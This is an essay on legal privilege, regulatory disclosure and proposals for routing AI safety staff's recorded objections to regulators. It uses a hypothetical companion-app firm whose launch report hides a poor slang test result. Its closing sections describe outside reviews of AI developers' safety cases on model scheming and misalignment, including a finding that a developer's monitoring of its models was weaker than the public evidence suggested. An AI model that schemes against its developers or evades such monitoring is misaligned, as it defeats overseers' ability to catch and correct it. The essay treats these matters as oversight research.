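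California's federal courts follow the Ninth Circuit's *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012). A lawyer had asked prosecutors to investigate the theft of his files. They subpoenaed the files at his request and promised not to give them to private parties unless the law or a court required it. The Ninth Circuit still found that he had waived the privilege. It reasoned that a promise made after the legal advice could not have encouraged anyone to speak frankly when seeking it. The subpoena did not preserve the privilege either, because he handed over everything without trying to claim it. A firm that receives a demand for counsel's memo should therefore object to the demand, rather than assume that receiving it protects the privilege.

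### What Rule 502 changed

Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which allows the clawback orders that Meta has used, nearly included a provision for selective waiver. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee suggested it in 2006, and the judges and lawyers drafting the rule published a version for comment. Corporate lawyers were among the provision's critics. Compliance Week's *Proposed Evidence Rule Leaves GCs Wary* reports that the Association of Corporate Counsel expected the government to demand privileged documents more often if companies could share them safely. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2008), the drafters dropped the provision because the effectiveness of government investigations was a policy question largely outside their competence.

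The rule that Congress passed in 2008 limits how far a waiver extends but does not prevent one. If the companion-app firm gave the memo to a federal agency, it would normally lose protection for that memo but not for counsel's other advice on the subject. A judge could extend the waiver to that advice if the waiver was intentional and fairness required reading the documents together. If the firm sent the agency a memo calling its marketing lawful, withheld a later one that doubted this, and then relied on the favourable memo in court, the family would have a strong argument for seeing both.

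Under Rule 502, a clawback order also binds people outside the lawsuit, whereas an agreement between a regulator and a firm binds only the two of them. Congress added a statement that the rule gives courts no basis for approving an agreed selective waiver during an agency investigation. The rule's limit on how far a waiver spreads applies to disclosures to federal agencies, so a firm that sent the memo to a state attorney general would have to look to state law. Arkansas is unusual in having written selective waiver into its evidence rules.

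Summarizing protected material for a regulator can also waive its protection. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge in Florida ruled that a law firm had waived work-product protection for its notes of witness interviews by describing them orally to the SEC. The companion-app firm could avoid that problem by sending the regulator the test logs, which a family could already obtain, without its lawyers' account of them.

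### Limited waiver in England

English judges accept that a document can stay confidential from everyone else after its owner has shown it to one person for one purpose. In *British Coal v Dennis Rye (No 2)* (1988), British Coal had given the police papers it prepared for a civil claim, and the Court of Appeal held that helping a criminal investigation didn't waive privilege in the civil case. In 2003 the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from New Zealand, reached the same conclusion about papers that a law firm had lent to its professional regulator's investigator on the understanding that the firm kept its privilege.

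The contrast with Qwest is clearest in *Property Alliance Group v RBS* (2015). The bank had given regulators privileged documents from its investigation into interest-rate manipulation, under agreements that let the regulators share or publish them in some circumstances. The High Court still let the bank withhold the documents from a customer who was suing it, although similar terms had counted heavily against Qwest.

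The companion-app firm could therefore give counsel's memo to Ofcom, which has no power to demand it, and still withhold it from a family suing in London. It should first agree in writing what Ofcom may use the memo for, because publishing the memo would probably end the protection. A firm with customers in both the UK and the US can't rely on English law alone, because an American judge could treat the same disclosure as an ordinary waiver of privilege.

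### The banking exception

Congress has created selective waiver for banks. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged information to a supervisor in the course of supervision can still claim the privilege against everyone else, though the supervisor can use the information against the bank. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that the rule saves banks from choosing between answering their regulators and protecting their legal advice.

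When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it didn't add the agency to that provision. The Bureau assured companies that they could safely share privileged material, but many wanted statutory protection, and Congress added the Bureau in December 2012. According to Debevoise's *New Law Protects Privileged Information Submitted to the CFPB from Waiver Claims* (2012), the amendment covers waiver claims by private plaintiffs and the Bureau's sharing of privileged material with other federal agencies. A safety regulator that relied only on its own assurances would probably meet the same reluctance.

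Bankers and their supervisors still disagree about whether examiners can insist on seeing privileged documents. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that they can't, while JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do with It* tells in-house lawyers to expect full interviews and examination of their records. The dispute matters less under the statute, because a bank that hands over privileged documents can still claim privilege over them in court.

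Outsiders might also obtain sensitive material from the supervisor's own files. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* describes how much state protection of examination records varies, from Delaware, which shields them strictly, to Michigan, where an old ruling allows state officers to testify about them. If a safety regulator received counsel's memo under a law like the banking one, the law would also have to stop outsiders from getting the memo from the regulator.

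The banking model suits the memo well. The regulator can read advice that it couldn't otherwise see, and the family is no worse off than if the firm had refused to share it. But the model doesn't protect the safety team's review, which was never privileged.

### Protected reports in hospitals and airlines

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 to encourage hospitals to write down their mistakes. Hospitals send reports and analyses of errors to "patient safety organizations", government-listed public or private bodies that study them and suggest improvements. Material that a hospital prepares for such an organization and then reports to it is privileged, so patients can't obtain it in a lawsuit and regulators can't subpoena it. Before it can be used in a criminal case, a judge must read it privately and find that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to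 the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. Hospitals also may not punish employees who report in good faith.

Sharing the material in the ways the Act allows doesn't waive the privilege, and a hospital may give the Food and Drug Administration material about a product the agency regulates. But the Act protects the analysis from regulators as much as from patients. A government that copied the whole scheme for technology firms would help them learn from each other's failures but would give the safety regulator very little information.

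The Act doesn't cover medical records or anything else a hospital keeps separately from its reporting system, even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organization. In 2014 Kentucky's highest court refused to protect information that state law required hospitals to put in incident reports, and Florida's highest court reached a similar result in 2017. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear either case. Under these rulings, a hospital can't hide a mandatory record by putting it in the protected system.

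Aviation encourages safety reporting more by forgiving errors than by keeping reports out of court. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, airline staff report their own errors to a committee representing the airline, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and usually a union. The FAA generally doesn't punish honest mistakes in reports that the committee accepts. Federal law also stops the FAA from releasing voluntarily submitted safety information if releasing it would discourage others from submitting such information and withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties.

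Those limits apply to the FAA, so people who sue an airline can still ask it for the reports. Judges have disagreed about whether the airline must hand them over. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal judge in Florida protected pilots' reports in 1997, but after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, another judge refused to recognise a privilege for such reports. Airline staff have kept reporting anyway, perhaps because pilots worry more about losing their licences than about a lawsuit against their employer. A technology firm has different incentives, since claims from families may cost it far more than any fine.

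### Self-critical analysis and environmental audits

Some companies have asked judges to create a privilege for honest self-criticism without a statute. The idea goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings that had reviewed a patient's care. Supporters of this "self-critical analysis" privilege argue that it should cover a candid internal review if the company has kept it confidential, the public benefits from such reviews, and companies would stop writing them if they weren't protected.

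Most courts have declined to adopt the self-critical analysis privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and the Ninth Circuit ruled that the privilege did not protect routine safety reviews. The judges thought companies had good reason to conduct these reviews even without the privilege, to avoid accidents and lawsuits. That reasoning fits the slang test, because the team needed it to judge the filter. It fits the later review less well, because the firm could have fixed the filter without writing a candid account of who had missed what.

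State legislatures have given more protection to environmental audits, in which a company checks its own compliance with pollution law. Oregon passed the first audit privilege in 1993, and more than twenty states adopted a privilege, immunity from penalties, or both. The privilege typically doesn't cover information that the law requires the company to collect, and a company can lose it by failing to correct violations promptly.

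There is little evidence that the secrecy produced more audits. A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little difference in auditing between states with these laws and states without them. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied companies that reported their own violations to the federal Environmental Protection Agency. Companies were more likely to come forward if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if the law gave them immunity for violations they reported. Immunity removes a punishment but doesn't keep documents secret, as privilege does, so the finding supports leniency toward firms that report their own faults much more than it supports secrecy. But a lenient regulator still couldn't protect the companion-app firm from a family's lawsuit.

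### What victims could lose

The strongest objection to these protections is that they keep the most useful document, the safety team's review, from the people the product harmed, even when the regulator has read it. The review may explain in two pages what a family's lawyers would need months to work out from test logs, and it may show what the firm knew and when.

Defenders reply that the underlying facts remain open to discovery, as with legal advice. This answer works fairly well for hospitals, because the patient's record exists before anyone analyses the error and the Act leaves it open. It is less convincing for a technology firm, because the facts often come from the firm's own tests. If a statute protected all data that a firm gathered for a regulator, the firm could run the slang test for the regulator and keep the 12% result secret. The family could repeat the test only if the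 firm had kept the old filter and they thought of using slang.

A law for technology firms would therefore have to exclude test results, messages and scoring rules from its protection, whoever asked for the test. The table leaves out this exclusion and applies each existing model unchanged. In its scenario, the firm voluntarily gives the regulator all three documents, and the family then sues.

| Model | Can the family get the slang test? | Counsel's memo? | The safety team's review? |
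|---|---|---|---|
| Most US federal courts | Yes | Yes, because the firm waived its privilege | Yes |
| *Diversified* | Yes | No | Yes |
| English limited waiver | Yes | No, if the regulator received it in confidence for a limited purpose | Yes |
| Banking law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Patient safety law | Yes, because the team ran it as ordinary work | Yes, because it existed outside the reporting system | No, if the team wrote it for the reporting system |
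| Aviation rules | Yes | Yes | Not from the regulator, but a court may order the firm to produce it |
| Environmental audit laws | Yes, unless it was part of the audit | Depends on the state | Usually no, if the firm promptly fixed the faults |

The banking approach is the easiest to defend because it shields only advice that was already secret. Protecting the review is risky, because the family would lose a document it can get today and nobody has measured how much candour the protection would produce. If legislators tried it, they could borrow the condition in the environmental laws and withdraw protection from any firm that did not repair the filter.

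## Proposals to send recorded dissent to regulators

Under a law that protects what firms share with regulators, firms can still choose what to share. The companion-app firm could hand over its test results and even its lawyer's memo without mentioning that the researcher and the head of safety had opposed the launch. Campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed several ways for regulators to hear more from safety staff, but these mostly depend on an employee choosing to speak.

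### What campaigners and legislators have asked for

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Under this proposal, the companies themselves would not have had to report anything to a regulator.

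Whistleblower groups mainly want legal protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, support Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act because it would protect people who report dangers even when no law has been broken. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. This would help outside testers, who often know as much about a model's faults as the developer's own staff.

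In July 2024, Woods and Walsh of Britain's Online Safety Act Network, which brings together more than 60 civil society groups and campaigners, responded to Ofcom's *Protection of Children Consultation*. They proposed that Ofcom's codes should require firms to test features during design and record their decisions on measures to reduce harm. They also complained that people like Arturo Bejar, who tried to raise risks to children while working for Instagram, had no route for doing so. Under their proposal, the companion-app firm would have to record its decision, but the wording doesn't mention staff who disagreed with it.

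In AI governance research, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) comes closest to proposing that companies report dissent. It recommends that developers' reports to regulators present the strongest counterarguments to their own safety conclusions. A company could do this honestly and still leave out the most useful fact. The companion-app firm, for example, might write that "the filter may perform less well on informal language" without adding that the person who tested it would have stopped the launch.

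*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends publishing summaries of a company's governance and sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels. Those channels would suit dissent records, since a firm is more likely to write frankly about a fault if its competitors won't read the record.

American legislators have focused on outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would make the largest AI developers hire independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the verifiers could see unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government within 72 hours. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bill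 was still in committee in September.

Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a draft bill with a similar 72-hour duty for evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would also protect whistleblowers (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could read an employee's objection if the developer had kept it. But the 72-hour reporting duty applies only to dangers on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the bill's summary includes no duty to report internal disagreement. No one is known to have proposed requiring firms to send their employees' objections to regulators, although someone may well have suggested it in a consultation response.

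### Five ways to tell the regulator

| Design | What the regulator would learn about the companion app | Who has proposed it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent annex to every assessment | The researcher's objection and the product manager's reply | No known proponent; *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks for counterarguments that the company writes | A firm can bury a serious objection among minor ones |
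| Notice when managers override a safety adviser | The head of safety opposed the launch | No known proponent for technology firms, but British nuclear sites have a similar rule | An adviser who gives way triggers nothing |
| Safety officer with direct access to the regulator | Whatever the head of safety chooses to pass on | No known proponent; the FRONTIER Act gives outside verifiers a similar role | The firm chooses the officer and can make the job unpleasant |
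| Confidential staff interviews | The researcher's opinion, if officials ask for it | Ofcom can already require interviews during an investigation | Officials have to know whom to ask |
| Limits on privilege for factual research | The miss rates, even if counsel commissioned the tests | No known proponent of a statute | Test results don't show who disagreed |

The annex would give the regulator the most information without the regulator having to ask for it, but it would also create the most paperwork. An override notice would create much less paperwork, since the regulator would hear only about cases in which a senior specialist and a manager couldn't agree. However, it would leave out dissent from a junior researcher whose boss sided with the manager.

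The GDPR already provides for a role similar to the safety officer. A data protection officer reports to the highest level of management and acts as the regulator's contact, and the firm can't dismiss the officer for doing the job. A safety officer with the same protection could call the regulator on 20 May, the day the product manager approved the launch. The officer might still not call, because the law can protect someone's job without protecting their bonus or their friendships at work.

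A statute could also limit privilege by providing that test methods, results and researchers' own drafts are never privileged, whoever commissioned the work. Judge Gonzalez Rogers took a step in this direction when she treated a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice. Lawyers would object, with some justification, that tests ordered for a lawsuit reveal how they plan to argue it. Legislators could meet that objection by exempting tests that lawyers order after someone has sued, provided the firm has also done ordinary testing.

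### Rejected advice at British nuclear sites

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches standard conditions to every nuclear site licence in Britain. Licence Condition 13 requires the operator to appoint a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of its operations. Five members, one of them independent, must attend each meeting. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference and can object to any member. The committee only advises, and managers remain responsible for decisions.

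The condition requires the operator to send ONR, within 14 days of each meeting, a full and accurate record of everything the committee discussed. The operator must also tell ONR promptly, with reasons, when "it is intended to reject" any of the committee's advice, even partly. The word "intended" means that ONR should hear about the disagreement while it can still intervene.

ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* counts the committee's view as advice only if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety, now or later, or lead to a breach of the licence conditions. The operator can reject smaller points without notifying ONR, though they should still appear in the minutes. When managers reject advice, they must record why and tell the committee's chair, who tells the members. ONR doesn't count employees, contractors or consultants as independent, and a retired employee can't be the only independent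 member.

Suppose the companion-app firm had a committee like this. If the committee advised delay and the product manager wanted to launch anyway, the firm would have to notify its regulator before 1 June. If the committee heard the researcher and sided with the manager, the firm would have no rejected advice to report. The regulator might still find the researcher's objection in the meeting's record, if anyone had raised it there. The condition therefore covers individual dissent only indirectly.

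The condition is in regular use. In June 2026, ONR (2026) reported on a request to change the terms of reference of the committee for Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset. It is much harder to tell how well the condition works, because the inspection guide gives no figures on rejected advice. ONR also warns inspectors in the guide that an operator can follow the arrangements properly without having an effective committee.

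Even a count of rejections would be ambiguous. A low count could mean that operators follow the advice to avoid having to explain themselves to ONR, which would be a success. It could also mean that committee members avoid giving formal advice that they expect managers to reject.

Nuclear operators also have more reason to comply with the condition than technology firms would, because they need a licence and depend on ONR's goodwill for decades. An app developer can usually launch without anyone's permission. A similar rule for technology firms would need its own penalties, and a regulator able to read a notice and react to it within days.

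### When a company changes its auditor

In the United States, Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a public company to disclose certain disagreements with its auditor when the auditor resigns, refuses reappointment or is dismissed. The rule covers any disagreement over accounting, financial disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if it hadn't been satisfied. This includes differences of opinion that nobody argued about and disputes that the auditor won.

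The company has four business days to file the disclosure, according to Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*. The disclosure must cover the company's last two financial years and the months up to the auditor's departure. The company must also ask the auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with its account. If the auditor refuses, the company should disclose that too, under SEC staff guidance.

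Another provision addresses companies that change auditors to get a more agreeable opinion. According to PwC's guide to the rules, if a company that has changed auditors soon accounts for similar transactions in a way the old auditor would apparently have rejected, it must disclose the earlier disagreement and the effect on its accounts.

Little public evidence shows how often this brings a real dispute into the open. A typical filing may contain nothing of interest. The legal educator PLI gives the example of a company that replaced its auditor in 2008 and reported no disagreements, and whose only mistake was to repeat the news in its annual report. The auditor's letter is a good check on a company that misdescribes a dispute, but a weak one if both sides prefer to part quietly, as an auditor with other clients to please may well do.

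The idea would also suit safety staff, though no one is known to have proposed it for them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and was for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under a rule like Item 304, a regulator would have received both accounts within days, along with a description of the safety dispute. The letters wouldn't have shown why OpenAI fired her, but the regulator could have investigated the product without settling that question.

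A safety version should be confidential, at least at first. Auditors are firms with professional reputations and their own lawyers, but an individual who disputes a former employer's account in a public filing risks their next job. An employer also shouldn't have to publish an unproven accusation against a named person.

### How staff and managers might respond

The most serious objection is that staff will stop dissenting. An engineer who would tell a product manager "I'm not sure about this" may hesitate if Ofcom could end up reading it. Secretary of State Blinken made the same argument when he resisted giving Congress the Kabul cable. Fear already deters some staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from filing objections, even though these mostly stay inside the agency.

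British health officials have had a similar argument about interviews. The UK government proposed a confidential "safe space" for staff who speak to NHS safety investigators, arguing that people are more candid if investigators use what they hear only to improve safety. The patient safety charity AvMA (2016) objected that families often spot inconsistencies in the evidence, which they can't do if they never see it. Parliament legislated for protected investigations in 2022.

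Both arguments apply to the companion app. The researcher might tell an official in private that the product manager's bonus depended on the launch date, but would probably never write that down. However, the family might be the only people who know that their daughter and her friends wrote almost entirely in slang. A regulator could keep the interview confidential while leaving the written objection, which the researcher produced as ordinary work, available to a court.

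Compulsory reporting could encourage dissent as well as deter it. Most people who had filed objections at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission doubted that the process achieved anything, and an outside reader might change that. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger in a technology firm. A cautious rule would cover only objections that employees deliberately file, not informal doubts. It would also let the firm give the regulator the author's job title instead of a name, although in a team of five the title could still identify the author.

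Managers can get round the rule more easily by giving the assessment to staff who are unlikely to object, or to nobody, than by intimidating people. In September 2025, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji criticised Meta in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* for using AI to assess the risks of new features and products. They work for EPIC, a privacy campaign group, and Meta would describe the change differently. But if software rates the risk and a product manager accepts the rating, there may be no researcher involved who could disagree.

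Firms that must report dissent should therefore also be required to have someone who could dissent. ONR's power to object to committee members would be too intrusive for most apps. A lighter alternative would be to require firms to say who did the testing and whether they took anyone off the work. If a firm named no person for the self-harm test, the regulator would at least know to ask why.

### Trivial objections, lawsuits and expertise

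A regulator that receives every objection may not read any of them. Safety paperwork tends to grow. According to the Hazards Forum, safety cases for offshore installations now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one. A firm could hide the slang test by submitting it with 60 complaints about minor matters such as button colours.

Both existing rules use a threshold to limit the number of reports. Item 304 covers disputes that would have changed the auditor's report, and ONR asks to be told about rejected advice only if ignoring it could seriously affect safety. Voluntary systems have also produced few reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received only about three differing professional opinions a year. That number would probably rise if filing one guaranteed an outside reader, but a regulator could handle ten times as many.

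Company lawyers will worry more about juries. In an American federal court, a family suing the firm could use a researcher's objection as though the firm had made it, because an employee wrote it about their own work. Sending the objection to a regulator wouldn't change that, but under a compulsory system people would have to write down objections they now make aloud or keep to themselves.

The firm does benefit, since its written reply can help it in front of a jury. Legislators could also let judges tell juries that an objection shows what one employee believed and doesn't prove that the product was defective. They shouldn't keep the objection out of court, because the family would lose a document that it can use today.

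Regulators may not have the expertise to judge who is right. Outside specialists can find faults in a developer's reasoning, but most regulators have few people who could do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such review, of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models was incapable of secretly working against its developers. The reviewers found important gaps, which they attributed more to the state of the field than to the company.

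But an objection reduces the expertise a regulator needs, because someone who knows the system has already pointed out the weakness. An official doesn't have to understand how the filter works to ask why nobody tested it on slang. Officials will still disagree with each other, and ONR has a written procedure for that, *Resolving Differences of Regulatory Opinion*.

Sending recorded dissent to regulators could do more harm than leaving them uninformed, because regulators fear blame. If a teenager dies after a regulator has received a researcher's objection and done nothing, newspapers will treat the regulator as complicit. Officials who foresee this may demand a delay whenever anybody objects, which would give managers a reason to discourage objections. The firm may also tell a jury that the regulator knew and didn't mind, so a rule should state plainly that receiving a notice doesn't amount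 to approval.

### A model rule

The following text, which no legislature has proposed, combines an override notice with the parts of the other designs that make it harder to evade.

1. A firm that must assess a product's safety shall name a safety adviser who does not report to the person responsible for the launch.
2. Anyone who worked on the assessment may file a written objection. The firm must report it if, supposing the objection is correct, the firm has understated a risk of serious harm or lacks good evidence that it has met one of its own safety limits. Withdrawing the objection does not end this duty unless new evidence has answered it.
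3. If the firm intends to go ahead despite such an objection, or against the adviser's advice, it shall first send the regulator the objection or advice in its author's words, the relevant test results and the decision-maker's reasons. For an urgent safety repair, it may send them up to three days afterwards.
4. The firm shall give the author's role instead of their name. The regulator may interview the author in confidence.
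5. The firm may withhold legal advice. It may not withhold test methods, results or researchers' own drafts, whoever commissioned the work, except for tests that counsel ordered for a lawsuit already under way.
6. If the firm removes the adviser, or takes anyone off the assessment after they object, it shall tell the regulator within four working days, describe any disagreement about safety in the previous two years, and invite that person to send their own account.
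7. The regulator's silence is not approval.

An existing head of safety could serve as the adviser, so a small firm wouldn't need to hire anyone. The exception for urgent repairs follows Licence Condition 13, which lets operators use a faster procedure for urgent safety proposals. Without the exception, a firm might have to leave a dangerous fault in place until it had completed the paperwork.

Under this rule, the companion-app firm would have to send something like this before 1 June:

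| Part of the notice | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision | Public launch on 1 June. The product manager approved it on 20 May against the advice of the head of safety. |
| Adviser's view | "Wait for the slang count, then decide." |
| Objection, from a safety researcher | "We have not shown that the filter meets the 5% limit for teenagers. I would not launch yet." |
| Results | The filter missed 40 of 1,000 messages in the main test and 24 of 200 in the slang test. Both sets of messages are attached. |
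| Reasons | The filter passed the test in the launch policy, and one person chose the slang sample. We will count the slang in 500 trial messages and stop the launch if we find 50 or more. |
| Drafts | The researcher's original report and the version that went to the product manager |
| Withheld | One memo of legal advice |
| Changes to the team | None since testing began |

The regulator loses very little when the memo is withheld, because the other rows contain everything it needs to ask a sensible question. It could compare the two drafts and see whether 12% had become "inconclusive" in the version sent to the product manager.

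Suppose the firm finishes its count on 29 May and finds slang in 38 of the 500 messages, or 7.6%. That is below the trigger of 50, so the firm's own condition allows the launch. The estimated overall miss rate is 4% × 0.924 + 12% × 0.076, or about 4.6%, within the 5% limit. But the slang test was small, and the filter's true miss rate on slang could plausibly be as high as 17%. At that rate the overall figure would be 4.99%.

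An official could do this calculation without knowing anything about language models, and the result would give them a reason to ask for a larger slang test without demanding that the firm postpone the launch. If the firm tested another 1,000 slang messages in June and the filter missed 170, the researcher's objection would have led to that discovery.

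## Checking whether an assessment is candid

Regulators, auditors and directors usually see a safety assessment only once it is finished. If counsel's misleading edit had survived at the companion-app firm, the part on self-harm might read:

> The filter met the 5% limit. A small exploratory test of informal language was inconclusive. After discussion, the firm approved the launch.

The firm could defend every sentence in the passage, and a busy official would probably read on without questioning it. Five checks could reveal what it hides. The documents are the sensible place to start, because they show whom to interview and what to ask. What anyone can find out depends on their powers. Ofcom can demand documents, a director can ask the chief executive, and an outside reviewer invited by the firm gets whatever the firm agreed to share.

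### Comparing the drafts

The reviewer should ask for every saved version, with dates and comments, starting with the one written by whoever ran the tests. The reviewer can then list the numbers, named harms and recommendations in the earliest draft and check which are missing from the last one. This is quicker than reading long versions side by side, where most changes are harmless. Here, the last draft omits the 12%, the 24 missed messages and "I would not release the app yet".

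A researcher may have removed a number after finding a scoring error, so its absence doesn't prove that anyone hid it. The reviewer should ask who took it out and why, then check the answer against the logs. If the firm says the reason is privileged, the reviewer can still judge whether the test results support the new wording.

A published list of changes makes it much easier to check whether an assessment is candid. When Anthropic was revising a risk report, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, published its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on the differences.

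Comparing drafts can't reveal a change people agreed on before writing began. A researcher who expects counsel to delete a figure such as 12% may write "inconclusive" in the first draft instead.

### Comparing the assessment with the firm's research

The reviewer should next ask for a list of the firm's studies, tests and complaint analyses on the subject, including cancelled ones, and mark which of them the assessment uses. The slang test would be on the list. Work by other departments can be just as useful. For example, the safety team lacked a figure for how often teenagers use slang, which the marketing team may have measured to make the chatbot sound like them.

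According to EPIC, the states that sued Meta relied heavily on the company's internal research and communications, which they had obtained through discovery. A regulator with powers like Ofcom's could ask for similar material without suing.

The firm draws up the list of studies itself, which is a weakness. A reviewer can check the list against records that people keep for other reasons, such as vendors' invoices, payments to research participants and logs of who searched the user data. A study that nobody ran won't appear in these records, so the reviewer should also ask for proposals that lawyers or managers refused.

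### Counting what the firm withholds

The reviewer should ask for a privilege log like the one a firm prepares for a lawsuit. Suppose the firm has 300 documents about the filter and withholds 60, most of them from the two weeks after the slang test. The timing has an innocent explanation, since people consult lawyers when a test goes badly. But if 40 of the 60 merely copied in a lawyer, the firm is probably claiming privilege too broadly. The overall share withheld is weaker evidence of this, because a firm facing a lawsuit has good reason to seek a lot of legal advice.

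Someone then has to read some of the documents. An outside regulator usually can't demand to see them, and a firm that shows them to an outside auditor risks waiving privilege in the United States. The board usually can demand to see them, because it acts for the client, so directors could ask a lawyer who had no part in the assessment to read a random 20 of the 60 documents.

If all 20 turned out to be privileged, the directors could be fairly confident that the firm had wrongly withheld no more than six of the 60. If it had wrongly withheld seven, the chance of a sample containing none of them would be less than 5%. But a random sample of 20 has a two-thirds chance of missing a single important document, so the lawyer should also read everything dated close to the slang test.

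Even a perfect log leaves out whatever people told counsel aloud.

### Interviewing staff in private

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how outsiders could check whether AI developers follow their own safety rules. It notes that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior management, but lists self-censorship among the obstacles. Employees may censor themselves because they expect candour to damage their careers, as some staff surveyed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do.

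Homewood and colleagues think firms can reduce the difficulties of outside review with ordinary auditing practices, such as choosing a competent reviewer and appointing an employee as liaison. They also expect company lawyers to oversee which documents a reviewer sees when confidentiality is a concern. That is reasonable for documents, but having a lawyer or liaison present at an interview would defeat its purpose, because the researcher would be speaking to the employer as well as the reviewer.

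The reviewer should choose the interviewees and, on a small team, see everyone for about the same length of time, so that being interviewed doesn't single anyone out. The interviewees should include people who have left or moved to other work. The reviewer shouldn't promise more secrecy than the law allows, since a court may be able to order disclosure of the notes.

Good questions invite facts:

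- Which result worried you most?
- What did you want to test but couldn't?
- What would you put back from an earlier draft?

The researcher can answer all of these questions without repeating legal advice, and the reviewer should say at the start that they don't want to hear any.

Interviews depend on who still works at the firm and what they remember. If the researcher who ran a test has resigned, an engineer may recall only that "someone did something with slang", but that is enough to send the reviewer to the test folder. An employee with a grievance may exaggerate, which the reviewer can also detect by checking the folder.

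### Looking for disagreements that vanished

An objection should end only when new evidence answers it, its author withdraws it and says why, or a named person overrules it. The reviewer should check that each objection in the early documents ended in one of these ways. At the companion-app firm, the researcher's objection disappeared between the first and last drafts without anyone running another test, which the phrase "after discussion" conceals. The reviewer should ask the researcher and the head of safety separately whether anything changed their minds.

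Staffing records can help explain why someone stopped commenting after three drafts. The person may have gone on holiday, or a manager may have taken them off the work.

A board can also look for missing dissent across many launches. Suppose an anonymous survey suggests that in one assessment out of five, someone on the team disagreed with the conclusion. If these disagreements occurred at random and were all recorded, the chance of 20 files in a row without an objection would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A run like that would suggest that staff weren't filing their objections or that someone was removing them, but it wouldn't show which launches to worry about.

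Objections that nobody voiced cannot be traced. The survey may reveal them, but only if staff trust that it is anonymous.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside reviewers of AI developers have made some of these checks. In August, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR read the internal version.

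Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

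The internal version of the report contained examples missing from the public one, and these persuaded METR that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what monitors miss could help someone evade them. The company could have vetoed or redacted METR's review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

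The review was fairly light, because METR worked only from the report and couldn't compare it with the research behind it. METR had more access for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, a draft of its own internal review, written answers and interviews with staff.

METR got much deeper access for two documents published in November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR spent about 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed employees. METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, where it agreed that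 the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Greater access came with more redactions. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Chan and Huamani add that the redactions limited what METR could say about its more detailed estimates of acceleration. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

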